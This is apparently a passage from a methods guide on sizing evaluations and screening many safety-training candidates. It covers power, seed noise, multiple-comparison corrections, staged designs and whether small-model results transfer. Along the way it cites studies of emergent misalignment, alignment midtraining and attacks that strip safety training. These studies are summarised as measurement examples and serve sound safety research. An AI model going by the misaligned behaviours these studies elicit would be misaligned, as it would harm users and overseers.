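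Many studies lack the resources to repeat training with several seeds. *SHARD* (2026) kept one trained model fixed and resampled its answers to 50 prompts five times, while acknowledging that this does not replace retraining. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) covers 104 combinations of model and training data without repeating them over seeds, so its error bars reflect only the evaluation data. Such error bars can be much too narrow. For one self-training method, Xu and colleagues measured how many problems the model stopped solving for each one it newly solved. Resampling the problems gave an interval of 0.46 to 0.79, but three training seeds gave results from 0.55 to 1.53.

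All 40 candidates share a baseline, so the team can reduce seed noise by training the baseline ten times, which takes only nine extra runs in total. With a seed standard deviation of 4 points, paired prompts and one run per candidate, this raises power at an alpha of 0.20 from 67% to 78%. By comparison, training every candidate three times would take 80 extra runs.

### Evaluations with fewer than a few hundred prompts

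The calculations so far rely on the normal curve, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for averages of large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that this approach fails for small evaluations. In simulations with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. The interval also has zero width when every answer gets the same mark, so a model with no harmful answers to ten prompts would seem to have a harm rate of exactly zero.

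They recommend two replacements. The *Wilson interval* uses a different formula, and for zero harmful answers out of ten it runs from 0% to 28%. The Bayesian interval starts by treating all harm rates as equally likely. After h harmful answers and s harmless ones, the harm rate follows a Beta(1 + h, 1 + s) distribution, and the interval is its middle 95%. Standard statistical software can compute either interval in a line or two of code.

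The Bayesian method can also compare two models. Suppose the baseline gives two harmful answers to ten prompts and the trained model gives none to another ten. The normal formula gives a one-sided P-value of 0.06, while comparing the two Beta distributions gives an 11% chance that the trained model is no better. Fisher's exact test, which is conservative with so little data, gives P = 0.24. If the baseline instead gives 40 harmful answers out of 200 and the trained model gives 24 out of 200, the normal and Beta calculations closely agree, at 1.4% and 1.5%. The 200-prompt screen is therefore large enough to use the normal formula unless harmful answers are rare.

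Some research on safety training uses ten-prompt evaluations. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of protecting a model's safety training against later tampering, with ten prompts and one training run per configuration. The best method by one measure still refused five of the ten requests after the attack, a rate of 50% with a Wilson interval of 24% to 76%. Akram and colleagues say their evaluation was too small to settle the tradeoff they report.

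Xu and colleagues show how such a small test can produce a false alarm. They tested whether training models on their own answers made them less likely to refuse harmful requests. With ten prompts, one training method appeared to reduce refusals by 10 points, which matched earlier reports that self-training harms safety. They then wrote 50 prompts, sampled four answers to each, and ran this larger test three times on the same trained models. The changes for that method were −5.0, −1.0 and −0.5 points.

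For a second training method, three runs on the same models gave results of −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points. The −11.5 result was statistically significant, and the researchers could easily have published it if they had run the test only once.

Even the larger test couldn't show that refusals were unaffected. The 200 answers came from only 50 prompts, so the standard error was 4.4 to 5.7 points, rather than the 3.2 to 3.5 that 200 independent answers would give. The smallest change the test could reliably detect was about 11 points, so Xu and colleagues conclude only that any change was smaller than that. They add that a larger test needs more prompts, not more samples. If the standard error is 5 points with 50 prompts, detecting a 5-point change with 80% power at a one-sided alpha of 0.05 would require about 310 prompts.

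Choosing a few especially informative prompts may not make a very small evaluation reliable. *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) tested several methods for shrinking large ability benchmarks this way. It counted a small version as reliable if it ranked two models in the same order as the full benchmark at least 80% of the time. With ten questions, no method could reliably rank models 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test. With 25 questions, 51% of comparisons between models of similar size were unreliable. Reliably ranking models with similar scores often took about 250 questions, and at that size choosing questions at random worked about as well.

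Careful selection helped with very small sets, especially when the models were far apart in performance. But the selection methods learn from other models' results on the full benchmark, and the main experiments used results from 300 models. A team with a new set of safety prompts will rarely have comparable data.

### Rare harms

A drop from 20% to 12% is fairly easy to detect because the baseline model misbehaves often. For rarer behaviour, the same proportional improvement needs a far larger evaluation. Kaur considers a model that gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts and a change that halves this to 0.5%. At an alpha of 0.05, AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, has 22.6% power to detect the improvement, and HarmBench, with 400 requests, has 18.7%. Reaching 80% power takes about 3,679 prompts per arm for a one-sided test and 4,670 for a two-sided one.

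A screen can use a looser alpha. The number of prompts per arm is

n = (z_α + z_β)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where the z values are the points on the normal curve that correspond to alpha and beta. At an alpha of 0.20 and 80% power, both are 0.84, and n comes to about 1,700. That is less than half of 3,679 but still more than eight times the size of the team's evaluation. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, power at this alpha would be roughly 54%.

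A clean result is also weak evidence when harm is rare. If a model gives no harmful answers to 200 prompts, its true rate could still be as high as 1.5% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval). A baseline model with a true rate of 1% would give no harmful answers about 13% of the time.

The team will often do better to use harder prompts that elicit harmful answers more often than to write thousands of prompts. Suppose the baseline gives harmful answers to 20% of the harder prompts. If the method also halves this rate, about 70 prompts per arm are enough for 80% power at an alpha of 0.20. Kaur warns against judging prompts only by how often they succeed, because prompts that elicit harmful answers from safe and unsafe models equally often cannot distinguish them. A method may also halve harmful answers to the hard prompts without affecting the rare failures that the team cares about.

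If the team chooses hard prompts by keeping those the baseline failed, some will be included only because the baseline was unlucky. A useless method will then fail fewer of them than the baseline did and appear to help. The team therefore has to score the baseline again, with new answers, after choosing the prompts.

### Choosing the size

The prompts and the training runs have to be sized together. Let δ be the smallest effect worth finding, v the variance of the prompt-by-prompt difference between the two models, s the standard deviation between seeds, and R the number of runs per arm. The number of prompts needed is then

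n = v / [δ²/(z_α + z_β)² − 2s²/R]

If the denominator is zero or negative, no number of prompts is enough and the team needs more training runs. The formula slightly overestimates how many prompts are needed, because it doesn't account for extra runs also averaging out some of the randomness in the answers.

With an 8-point effect, an alpha of 0.20, 90% power and paired prompts with a correlation of 0.5, v is 0.136. Rounded to the nearest ten, the numbers of prompts are:

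| Standard deviation between seeds | 1 run per arm | 2 runs | 3 runs | 5 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 points | 220 | 130 | 120 | 110 |
| 4 points | Impossible | Impossible | 380 | 170 |

A team can work through the calculation as follows:

1. Fix the smallest effect worth finding, alpha and the power it wants, and write them down before training any candidates.
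2. Score the baseline and one or two earlier trained models on the same prompts. Subtract the marks prompt by prompt and take the variance of the differences as v. If many prompts share a template, multiply v by 1 + (m − 1)ρ.
3. Retrain some recipes without changing anything but the seed. Five runs of one recipe are a poor guide, since the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. Two runs each of ten recipes narrow this to between 0.7 and 1.8 times, if seed noise is similar across the recipes. The gaps between runs include randomness in the answers, so the team should subtract that part of the variance.
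4. Have people label a sample of answers, and estimate how many harmful ones the grader catches and how many harmless ones it flags. Multiply δ and s by the difference between these two rates, and calculate v from the grader's marks. With the 90% and 5% grader, a seed standard deviation of 2 points and two runs per arm, the evaluation grows from about 130 prompts to about 280, assuming the grader's mistakes on the two models are independent.
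5. Compare the cost of more prompts with the cost of more runs, and choose the cheapest combination that meets the target. For fewer than about 200 prompts, or when either model gives only a handful of harmful answers, check the power by simulating the screen with the exact or Bayesian test that the team will use.
6. If every combination is too expensive, calculate the power of the largest evaluation the team can afford and record it alongside the results, so that nobody later mistakes a dropped method for one that doesn't work.

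## Screening many candidates on a fixed budget

So far we have considered each comparison with the baseline separately, but a real screen makes 40 of them at once. With that many comparisons, at least one candidate is more likely to look like a winner by chance. Every result also usually depends on the same baseline score, and the team must decide how to divide a fixed amount of testing among the candidates.

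### Corrections for many comparisons

The *Bonferroni correction*, the simplest way to deal with many comparisons, divides alpha by the number of comparisons. It keeps the chance of even one false positive, the *family-wise error rate*, at or below the original alpha. With 40 candidates, alpha falls from 0.05 to 0.00125 and the pass mark rises from 6.0 to 11.0 points. A useful method has a true benefit of 8 points, so it now passes only if noise adds at least 3 points to its measured benefit. Power drops to about 20%, and the screen misses more than six of the eight useful methods.

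*Holm's method* gives the same guarantee and is slightly more lenient. It sorts the P-values, tests the smallest at 0.05/40, the next at 0.05/39 and so on, and stops at the first P-value above its threshold.

The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* limits something else, the *false discovery rate*, which is the expected share of useless methods among those that pass. The team picks a limit q, sorts the P-values, and finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is no more than kq/40. The first k methods pass. Because the cut-off depends on the data, the figures for this procedure are approximate:

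| Rule | Alpha it amounts to | Useful methods kept (of 8) | Useless methods kept (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.05 | 5.7 | 1.6 |
| Bonferroni | 0.00125 | 1.6 | 0.04 |
| Holm | 0.0013 | 1.7 | 0.04 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, q = 5% | 0.003 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, q = 20% | 0.03 | 5.0 | 0.9 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, q = 50% | 0.15 | 7.0 | 4.7 |

Screening doesn't require a Bonferroni or Holm correction. These corrections are designed for situations where one false positive spoils the whole result, but in a screen each false positive costs about the same, one wasted confirmatory test. The formula for the best pass mark already includes this cost and doesn't depend on the number of candidates. If the base rate and the costs are the same, the best alpha is the same for 400 candidates as for 40.

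Benjamini–Hochberg is more useful, as long as q is set much higher than a journal would accept. With q at 50%, it is equivalent to an alpha of about 0.03 when 2 of the 40 candidates are useful, 0.15 when 8 are, and 0.32 when 20 are. For a team that thinks losing a useful method is five times as bad as keeping a useless one, the best alphas were 0.04, 0.16 and 0.36. So the procedure comes close to the best alpha without the team having to guess the base rate.

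The stricter corrections belong in the confirmatory tests. Suppose the team screens at an alpha of 0.20 and sends about 14 methods, an expected 6.4 of them useless, to confirmatory tests at 0.025. The chance that at least one useless method passes is about 15%. Dividing 0.025 by 14 lowers that chance to about 1%, but keeping 90% power then takes about 730 prompts per model instead of 440. The divisor is 14 rather than 40 because the confirmatory tests use fresh data. A claim based on the screen alone would need to divide by 40.

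Even a confirmatory test may not need a correction for multiple tests. *Controlling type I error rates in multi-arm clinical trials* describes a long dispute over whether a trial of several treatments should limit the chance of any false positive or count as several parallel trials. Molloy, White and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplicity adjustments in parallel-group multi-arm trials sharing a control group*, argue that distinct treatments should not require a correction. Nguyen, Kästel and colleagues (2026), in *The use of complex clinical trials*, reviewed European regulators' advice on 29 such trials. The regulators generally accepted uncorrected tests in exploratory trials. They objected to them in confirmatory trials of several treatments for one disease, unless the developer could justify treating the arms as independent. Different doses of one drug did not count as independent. By the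 same reasoning, three unrelated training methods could each be tested without a correction, but ten settings of one recipe would need one.

In *Ranking by Lifts*, Basu and Berman (2024) recommend controlling the false discovery rate in A/B tests even if a second stage retests the best variation from each experiment. In their simulations, where 80% of the variations had no effect, up to half of the discoveries made without correction were false. But the companies they consider pay to switch to the winning variation, and a company that runs thousands of experiments also runs thousands of second stages. These conditions support correcting the last test before adoption much more strongly than correcting the first.

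### How the corrections perform on small evaluations

Textbook guarantees assume well-behaved data, which small evaluations often don't provide. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated eleven ways of handling many comparisons while building the evalstats software package. The simulations compared every pair among 3 to 20 models on 15 to 1,000 test items, with a target family-wise error rate of 5%. Power here means the chance that the best model is found to differ significantly from every other model.

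| Correction | Any false positive, yes-or-no scores | Power | Any false positive, continuous scores | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 2.3% | 21.0% | 3.1% | 39.3% |
| Holm | 2.3% | 21.9% | 3.1% | 40.5% |
| Shaffer | 2.3% | 22.8% | 3.1% | 41.6% |
| Romano–Wolf | 3.5% | 22.8% | 4.0% | 41.5% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 2.5% | 26.0% | 3.5% | 45.5% |

Bonferroni was even stricter than intended. With yes-or-no scores, its actual error rate was 0.2% on 15 items and still only 2.6% on 100. The Romano–Wolf method uses resampling to account for the correlation between comparisons, which brings its error rate closer to the permitted level. Arawjo recommends it for 30 or more items, except when any group has fewer than five instances of the rarer outcome. On real benchmark data with ten items, Romano–Wolf's error rate reached 7.8%.

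The recommended method for smaller samples is Shaffer's, which improves on Holm's by using logical links between pairwise comparisons (if A differs from B, then C can't equal both). A screen that compares each candidate only with a baseline has no such links, so Shaffer's method is no better than Holm's there.

Benjamini–Hochberg had the most power, but its low error rates come from simulations in which no model was better than any other. Every discovery is false in that case, so the procedure also limits the family-wise error rate. When some models do differ, it permits more false positives than the other methods. The power figures also don't apply to the 40 candidates, because beating 19 rivals is harder than beating one baseline.

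### One baseline for every comparison

Most teams score the baseline once and compare all 40 candidates with that score, rather than scoring it again on separate prompts for each candidate. This is efficient, and *Correcting for multiple-testing in multi-arm trials* gives the shared control group as a main reason for testing several treatments in one trial. But any random error in the baseline score then affects all 40 comparisons.

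The baseline's score on 200 prompts has a standard error of 2.8 points. If it happens to score 22.8% instead of its true 20%, every candidate appears 2.8 points better than it is. With the usual 6.0-point pass mark, the results depend heavily on that one score:

| Baseline's measured rate | Useful methods that pass (of 8) | Useless methods that pass (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| 17.2% | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| 20.0% | 6.5 | 0.1 |
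| 22.8% | 7.9 | 2.7 |
| 25.7% | 8.0 | 14.1 |

The averages over many screens are the same as before, 5.7 useful methods and 1.6 useless ones, but the mistakes now come in groups. Nguyen and colleagues show that, in general, a shared control makes at least one false positive less likely but two or more more likely. In this screen, the chance of at least one falls from 81% to about 34%, while the chance of five or more rises from 2% to about 11%. A bad draw can also make Benjamini–Hochberg perform worse, because many small P-values loosen its cut-off when the team should be suspicious of them.

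A team can raise power without collecting more answers by testing the baseline on more prompts than each candidate. When K candidates share a baseline and all scores are about equally noisy, the best split of a fixed total gives the baseline √K times as many prompts as each candidate. For example, testing 40 candidates and a baseline on 200 prompts each takes 8,200 answers. With the same total split into 177 prompts per candidate and about 1,120 for the baseline, the standard error of each difference falls from 3.6 to 2.7 points, and power at an alpha of 0.05 rises from 71% to 90%.

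Scoring every model on the same prompts also helps, as does giving the baseline several answers per prompt and several training runs.

The candidates themselves can reveal a bad baseline score. If most of them do nothing, the median candidate should score close to the baseline. In the example the median improvement should be about 1 point, so a median of 4 suggests that the baseline was unlucky, and the team should score it again on new prompts before it keeps or drops anything. (This check fails if most candidates really help a little, for example because they all include the same extra training data.)

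The team should not reuse last month's baseline score if someone has since updated the grader. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration similarly discourages drug trials from comparing a new treatment with patients who enrolled before the trial added it.

### Keeping the top few

A team can avoid the baseline problem by ranking the candidates and keeping the best seven. An error in the baseline score shifts every measured improvement by the same amount, so it doesn't change the ranking. With 200 prompts per candidate, about 6.5 of the top seven are useful, whereas a fixed threshold passes an average of 7.3 candidates, of which 5.7 are useful. Ranking also fixes the number of confirmatory tests, which helps if the team has the budget for exactly seven.

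It also makes it easy to compare ways of spending a budget. Suppose the team can score 8,000 answers in total, keeps the top seven, and can get more candidates at the same 20% base rate:

| Candidates | Prompts for each | Useful methods among the seven kept |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 400 | 4.0 |
| 40 | 200 | 6.5 |
| 80 | 100 | 6.4 |
| 160 | 50 | 5.7 |
| 320 | 25 | 4.7 |

With 20 candidates, only four are useful, and the team finds them all. With 320, 64 are useful, but the evaluation is too noisy to pick them out. The choice between 40 and 80 would hardly matter if adding candidates used none of the budget, but each one needs a training run. If a run uses as much of the budget as scoring 100 answers, doubling the pool to 80 on the same total budget leaves 50 prompts for each candidate, and only about 5.2 of the seven are useful. The base rate will probably fall too, since most teams try their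 best ideas first. However, if scores vary a lot between training seeds, extra prompts help less than the table implies.

Ranking always selects some candidates, so the team runs seven confirmatory tests even if all 40 candidates are useless. With a 6.0-point pass mark, it would run two on average in that case. Cancer researchers have the same problem with "pick the winner" trials, which give several treatments to separate groups and take the best one forward. Yap, Pettitt and Billingham (2013) point out in *Screened selection design for randomised phase II oncology trials* that such a trial declares one treatment superior every time, even if all the treatments are equally good.

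Their *screened selection design*, meant for two leukaemia treatments with up to 29 patients each, adds a minimum standard. A treatment is dropped if none of its first 14 patients has a complete response, and it needs at least two complete responses among 29 patients to qualify. If both treatments qualify, the trial picks the one with more responses. In simulations with a true response rate of 1% for both, the design correctly chose neither 95% of the time. With rates of 20% and 35%, it chose the better treatment 90% of the time, the same as picking the winner without the minimum standard. When one treatment was useless and the other had a 20% rate, the minimum standard lowered the chance of choosing the good one from 99.7% to 95.0%.

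A stricter version requires the winner to lead by 5 points and otherwise uses other criteria, such as safety, to make the choice. The equivalent for training methods is to set a minimum improvement, rank the methods that meet it, and break near-ties by cost or by side effects on the model's abilities. This brings back the comparison with the baseline, but only to decide which methods qualify.

For candidates that differ in value and cost, Basu and Berman propose a more refined ranking, which orders borderline candidates by expected gain relative to the expected loss from a wrong choice. To rank equally, a method that needs an expensive confirmatory test would have to look more promising than one that is cheap to check.

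### Testing in two stages

Many useless candidates look bad early, and the team can save money by stopping there. The standard way to do this in cancer research is *Simon's two-stage design*. *Phase II study of selumetinib* (Kenney, Kunst and colleagues, 2021) used it to test a drug against pancreatic cancers with a particular mutation. The trial was designed to distinguish a response rate of 5%, too low to pursue, from one of 30%, with alpha and beta both at 0.10. It would treat seven patients and stop if none responded. Otherwise it would continue to 21 patients, and the drug would need at least three responses.

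If the true response rate is 5%, the chance that none of the first seven patients responds is 0.95⁷, or 70%. If the rate is 30%, the chance is 0.7⁷, or 8%. The trial therefore needs about 11 patients on average for a useless drug and 20 for a useful one. Its actual alpha is 0.06 and its beta is just under 0.10, so more than four-fifths of its false negatives occur because none of the first seven patients responds.

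The selumetinib trial stopped early after none of its first eight patients responded, but three of them went at least six months without progression. Kenney and colleagues cautiously suggest that this might indicate some benefit, since the drug tends to halt the growth of these cancer cells rather than kill them. They also suspect that the dose was too low. A stopping rule based only on tumour shrinkage will reject a drug that works by holding tumours steady, and the trial will end before a second stage can correct the mistake.

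The same design works for prompts that almost always elicit harm. Suppose the baseline answers only 5% of a set of prompts safely, and a useful method would raise this to 30%. The team gives each trained model seven of the prompts and drops the method if every answer is harmful. Otherwise it continues to 21 prompts and requires at least three safe answers in total. Screening all 40 candidates this way takes about 520 answers instead of 840. The team must draw the first seven prompts at random from the 21, or the early decision will depend on which topics come first.

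For the 8-point effect in the main example, the team could look after 100 of the 200 prompts:

| Rule after 100 prompts | Useless methods dropped early | Useful methods dropped early | Useful methods that finally pass (of 8) | Prompts saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No early look | None | None | 5.7 | None |
| Drop if there is no improvement | 50% | 6% | 5.6 | 21% |
| Drop if the improvement is below 3 points | 72% | 17% | 5.3 | 30% |

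The gentler rule loses few extra useful methods, because most of those it drops would have failed at 200 prompts anyway. Training runs can be staged in the same way. Giving each of the 40 candidates one run, and the better half two more, takes 80 runs, compared with 120 if every candidate gets three.

Many two-stage designs usually share the same error rates. For response rates of 5% and 25%, with an alpha of 0.05 and a beta of 0.10, Qin and colleagues list one design that starts with 9 patients and may need 30 in total, and another that starts with 15 and needs at most 25. If the drug is useless, the first uses 16.8 patients on average and the second 20.4. A team that expects most of its candidates to fail should prefer the first kind.

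### Looking at results as they arrive

Checking evaluation scores as they come in, and stopping when a method seems to have won, raises alpha above the intended level. If a team looks three times at equal intervals and passes the method whenever an ordinary two-sided test gives P < 0.05, the real alpha is about 0.11. With five looks it is about 0.14.

*Group sequential designs* allow planned looks at the data during an experiment by testing each at a stricter level than the overall alpha. *Increasing efficiency of preclinical research by group sequential designs* (Neumann, Grittner and colleagues, 2017) gives the levels for three looks and an overall alpha of 0.05. Pocock's version uses 0.0221 at every look. The O'Brien–Fleming version uses 0.0006, then 0.0151, then 0.0471, so it rarely stops early but loses almost no power at the final look. In simulated mouse experiments with a large true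 effect, the O'Brien–Fleming version needed 31 animals on average, compared with 36 for a fixed test, and had nearly the same power (82% against 83%). Stopping early for success exaggerates the measured benefit slightly more than a fixed test does.

The points above apply to looks that can pass a method. A look that can only drop a method never raises alpha, because it gives a useless method no extra chance to pass, but it does raise beta. Neumann and colleagues also simulated a larger experiment that stopped halfway if P was above 0.5. This ended 51% of the experiments with no true effect, 19% of those with a medium effect and 1% of those with a large one. A screen saves most of its money by dropping methods, so a team can often leave out early passes altogether and then needs no correction for its looks.

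Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, applied Pocock's method to the results of 206 models that handle images and text. They discarded a model once it was clearly below 60 points and stopped testing the others once their scores were known to within 2 points. This took 30% of the full set of test items, compared with 50% without the 60-point rule. In head-to-head comparisons, pairs more than 2 points apart usually needed less than 40% of the items, while pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed all of them. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of such methods, also warns that close models may require almost the full benchmark. Stopping early will therefore save little when most candidates are near-duplicates and the screen has to separate them. Arviv and colleagues did not correct for comparing many pairs, so their error rates apply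 to one comparison at a time.

Pocock's method requires the team to fix the maximum number of looks in advance. *CELEUS* (2026) describes *anytime-valid* intervals for teams that want to watch results continuously. These intervals remain correct whenever someone decides to stop, but they are wider than an ordinary interval from the same data.

### Successive halving and slow starters

Machine learning researchers often choose training settings with a more aggressive scheme called *successive halving*, described in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015). It gives every candidate the same small budget, discards the worse half, and repeats with more resources for each survivor until one candidate remains.

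Suppose the team gives all 40 candidates 50 prompts, keeps the best 20, gives those another 100 prompts each, and keeps the best ten. This takes 4,000 answers, and about 7.1 of the ten are useful. Halving the field this way is a modest improvement over giving every candidate 100 prompts, which also takes 4,000 answers but yields 6.6 useful methods. Giving every candidate 200 prompts would yield 7.6 but take twice as many answers. The original halving algorithm looks for the single best candidate, which is rarely the purpose of a screen. The team should stop halving while it still has more candidates than the number of useful methods it expects, because cutting to five would discard at least three of the eight.

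Each round can add training time instead of prompts, but this is riskier. A method that starts slowly may leave the model unchanged for the first half of training and then bring harmful answers down to 12%. If the first cut comes before the improvement, the method looks like a useless one and survives about 40% of the time. More prompts won't help, since they would only measure the absence of an early effect more precisely. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) states that successive halving depends on the ranking in one round closely matching the ranking in the next.

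The other staged designs have the same weakness when their early look comes partway through training. A Simon-style rule drops the slow method for having no early successes, and a group sequential test drops it for futility. A screened selection design drops it for failing the minimum standard, even if it would have ranked first after full training. If every model finishes training before evaluation begins, these designs can still drop a method because of bad luck, but not because it was slow to improve.

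*Hyperband* (2016) recommends starting with fewer candidates and training each for longer if methods take a long time to separate. *An Asymptotically Optimal Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithm and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2020) explains that the Hyperband algorithm runs successive halving several times, starting with many candidates on tiny budgets in one run and fewer candidates on larger budgets in others. A method that is slow to show its advantage may therefore survive the early cuts in at least some of the runs.

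A safety team can also use its own records to choose when to make the first cut. It can take the methods that eventually proved useful, score their saved half-trained models, and count how many would have ranked outside the top half at that point. If several would have, the first cut is too early.

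## Useful methods that a larger sample would not save

Most of the useful methods lost so far failed the screen through bad luck, which more prompts would make less likely. But the screen measures a method's benefit in a small model after a short training run, while the team cares about the benefit in the model it eventually wants to make safer. If a method would help that model but does nothing in the small setting, adding prompts will not help it pass the screen.

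Suppose two of the eight useful methods have no effect in the small setting. Each would pass 5% of the time, like a useless method, so the screen's real power across all eight is about 54% rather than 71%. Unlimited prompts would raise it only to 76%. Failures to detect these two methods are *systematic* false negatives, so repeating the screen in the same setting will usually give the same wrong answer and make it look better supported.

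### Why a small setting can hide a benefit

Some methods need an ability that the small model lacks. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for its better answers, so it teaches little if the model almost never gives a good one. Wen and colleagues report that ideas based on reinforcement learning, or on in-context learning (where a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt), mostly failed on their small models but might work on more capable ones. They did not test this, but Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, found something similar with school maths problems. In a model with 0.5 billion parameters, a reinforcement learning method did slightly worse than the best of the less compute-intensive methods. At 1.5 billion parameters it beat them all, which Li attributes to the larger model solving enough problems to learn from its own solutions.

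Safety training may also require a minimum model size. *aiXamine* (2026) compared models of different sizes within three families and found that safety levelled off at around 4 billion parameters. It suggests that smaller models may lack the capacity to generalise safety principles. Some of Chen and colleagues' target models were below that size. But *aiXamine* compared finished models rather than training methods, and how developers had trained the models mattered more than size.

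A benefit can also shrink in a small model rather than disappear. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, trained models on pairs of safe and unsafe answers in stages, from easy to hard. The advantage over ordinary training grew with model size across three Qwen3 models. If a method improves results by 8 points in a large model but only 4 in the small one, it passes the screen 29% of the time at an alpha of 0.05 and 60% of the time at 0.20. A team that expects this should make its evaluation large enough to detect the smaller benefit.

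Other methods work at every model size tested. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes adding safety reflections to pretraining text. Attacks succeeded less often against models trained this way than against either alternative, at sizes from 135 million to 4 billion parameters.

Sometimes a training run fails for reasons unrelated to the idea being tested. The gradient determines how each training step changes the model, and if it grows out of control (an *exploding gradient*), training can ruin the model. Wen and colleagues point out that a search guided only by scores might abandon a whole line of research after such a failure, whereas an AI agent that reads the training logs could fix the settings and try again. In Li's comparison, the smallest model scored 19.6% before training and 0.15% after training with one algorithm, but the logs contained invalid numbers, so the drop is very weak evidence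 against the algorithm.

Poorly chosen settings are harder to spot when the run finishes normally. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a small model on two versions of the same web text, one with more of the duplicates removed. The original version was better at one ordinary learning rate (the size of each training step), and the other was better at a slightly higher rate. They explain this with an approximation for how one step at learning rate η changes the model's error on test data:

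change ≈ −ηa + ½η²b

Here *a* measures how well the training data push the model in the right direction, and *b* measures the curvature of the error along the path the model takes. At a very low learning rate, the ranking of the data depends on *a*, but at an ordinary rate *b* can reverse it. Using the same learning rate for every candidate favours those that happen to suit that rate, even though it looks fair.

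Wang and colleagues recommend training small models at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, but they tested this on pretraining data. In a short safety training run, a rate that low might leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so a team should probably try two ordinary learning rates instead.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tested a safety method that seems to depend heavily on its settings. They taught a model that unsafe behaviour belongs in a specially labelled context, trained it on harmful advice under that label, and then tested it without the label. In a model with 120 billion parameters, the rate of misaligned behaviour on tests unlike the training data was 17% with one version of the method and 41% without it. The benefit did not reliably carry over to models with 30 and 550 billion parameters from the same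 family. O'Brien and colleagues attribute this to the settings, which would explain why the method had trouble in the larger model as well as the smaller one. A screen at 30 billion parameters would probably have dropped it. (The loss would have been modest, since a simpler technique based on system prompts did better overall.)

A short training run can also fail to produce the harm a method is supposed to prevent. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that models learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned on unrelated questions. In one example, misalignment was present after 40 training steps but not after 8. If a team compares prevention methods using models trained for only 8 steps, the baseline will show no misalignment, so no method can improve on it.

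The same problem arises whenever the baseline is already close to the best possible score. If the small model gives harmful answers to only 4% of prompts, no method can lower that rate by 8 points. The room for improvement can depend on a single setting. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful, and then measured how often the model declined power or resources that it didn't need. With the model's step-by-step reasoning switched off, this rate was 30 points lower when three-quarters of the advice was harmful than when all of it was correct. With reasoning on, the difference was about 1 point, too small to distinguish from zero. A method that prevented all of the damage would therefore show a large benefit with reasoning off and no detectable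 benefit with it on.

A method that corrects one behaviour can also fail a screen that averages scores across several. In a preliminary run by Kaplan, fine-tuning on harmful advice lowered the score for declining power and resources by about 18 points, but the overall score across seven behaviours fell by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise.

### Benefits that exist only in the small setting

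A small setting can also make a method look better than it is. *Alignment midtraining* trains a model on documents about well-behaved AIs, between its initial training and the later training that shapes it into a finished product. Tice and colleagues reported that this improved alignment. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes a test on a model similar in size to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents in which an AI chooses the aligned action and another on the same number in which it chooses the misaligned one. A third copy got neither set. All three then went through reasoning training, without any safety training.

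The effects on questions close to the documents tended to disappear after reasoning training. The three copies still ranked in the expected order on multiple-choice questions of this kind, but the gaps were smaller than those Tice and colleagues found. In most of the chat evaluations, aligned and misaligned documents led to similar scores. On agentic tasks, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly. A screen that used only the multiple-choice questions and skipped reasoning training could easily have passed this method.

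The copy trained on misaligned documents was a valuable control. In the chat evaluations, both copies trained on extra documents did at least as well as the copy without them. If the researchers had compared only the copy trained on aligned documents with the copy without extra documents, they might have credited the aligned documents with an improvement that misaligned documents also produced.

OpenAI's researchers tested midtraining with one kind of document, in one amount, at one point in training. They suggest that different data, more data, or earlier insertion might work better. The result is good evidence against this recipe but much weaker evidence against midtraining in general.

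A screening team can guard against this error with fairly little effort by including some prompts that look nothing like the training data and putting each promising model through a short version of whatever training would normally come next.

### How often small-scale rankings hold

The best measurements come from research on choosing pretraining data. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models of 14 sizes on each of 25 datasets. For about 80% of dataset pairs, the one that was better at 150 million parameters was also better at 1 billion. They also tried eight ways of extrapolating from several small sizes, and none beat ranking the datasets at one size for the same amount of computing.

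If the scores at both sizes follow a normal distribution, 80% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.81 between the two sets of scores. Among 40 candidates, about 65% of the best eight at the large size would then be in the top eight at the small size, and about 95% would be in the top half. This is another reason for a screen to keep more methods than the team ultimately wants.

The other measurements disagree widely:

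| Source | Candidates | Small and large models | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnusson and colleagues | 25 datasets | 150 million and 1 billion parameters | About 80% of pairs in the same order |
| Wang and colleagues | 23 datasets, ordinary learning rates | 70–125 million parameters and GPT-2 Large | Rank correlation below 0.75 |
| Wang and colleagues | The same datasets, very low learning rates in the small models | The same | Rank correlation above 0.92 |
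| Li | 5 fine-tuning algorithms | 1.5 and 7 billion parameters | 1 of 10 pairs in the same order |

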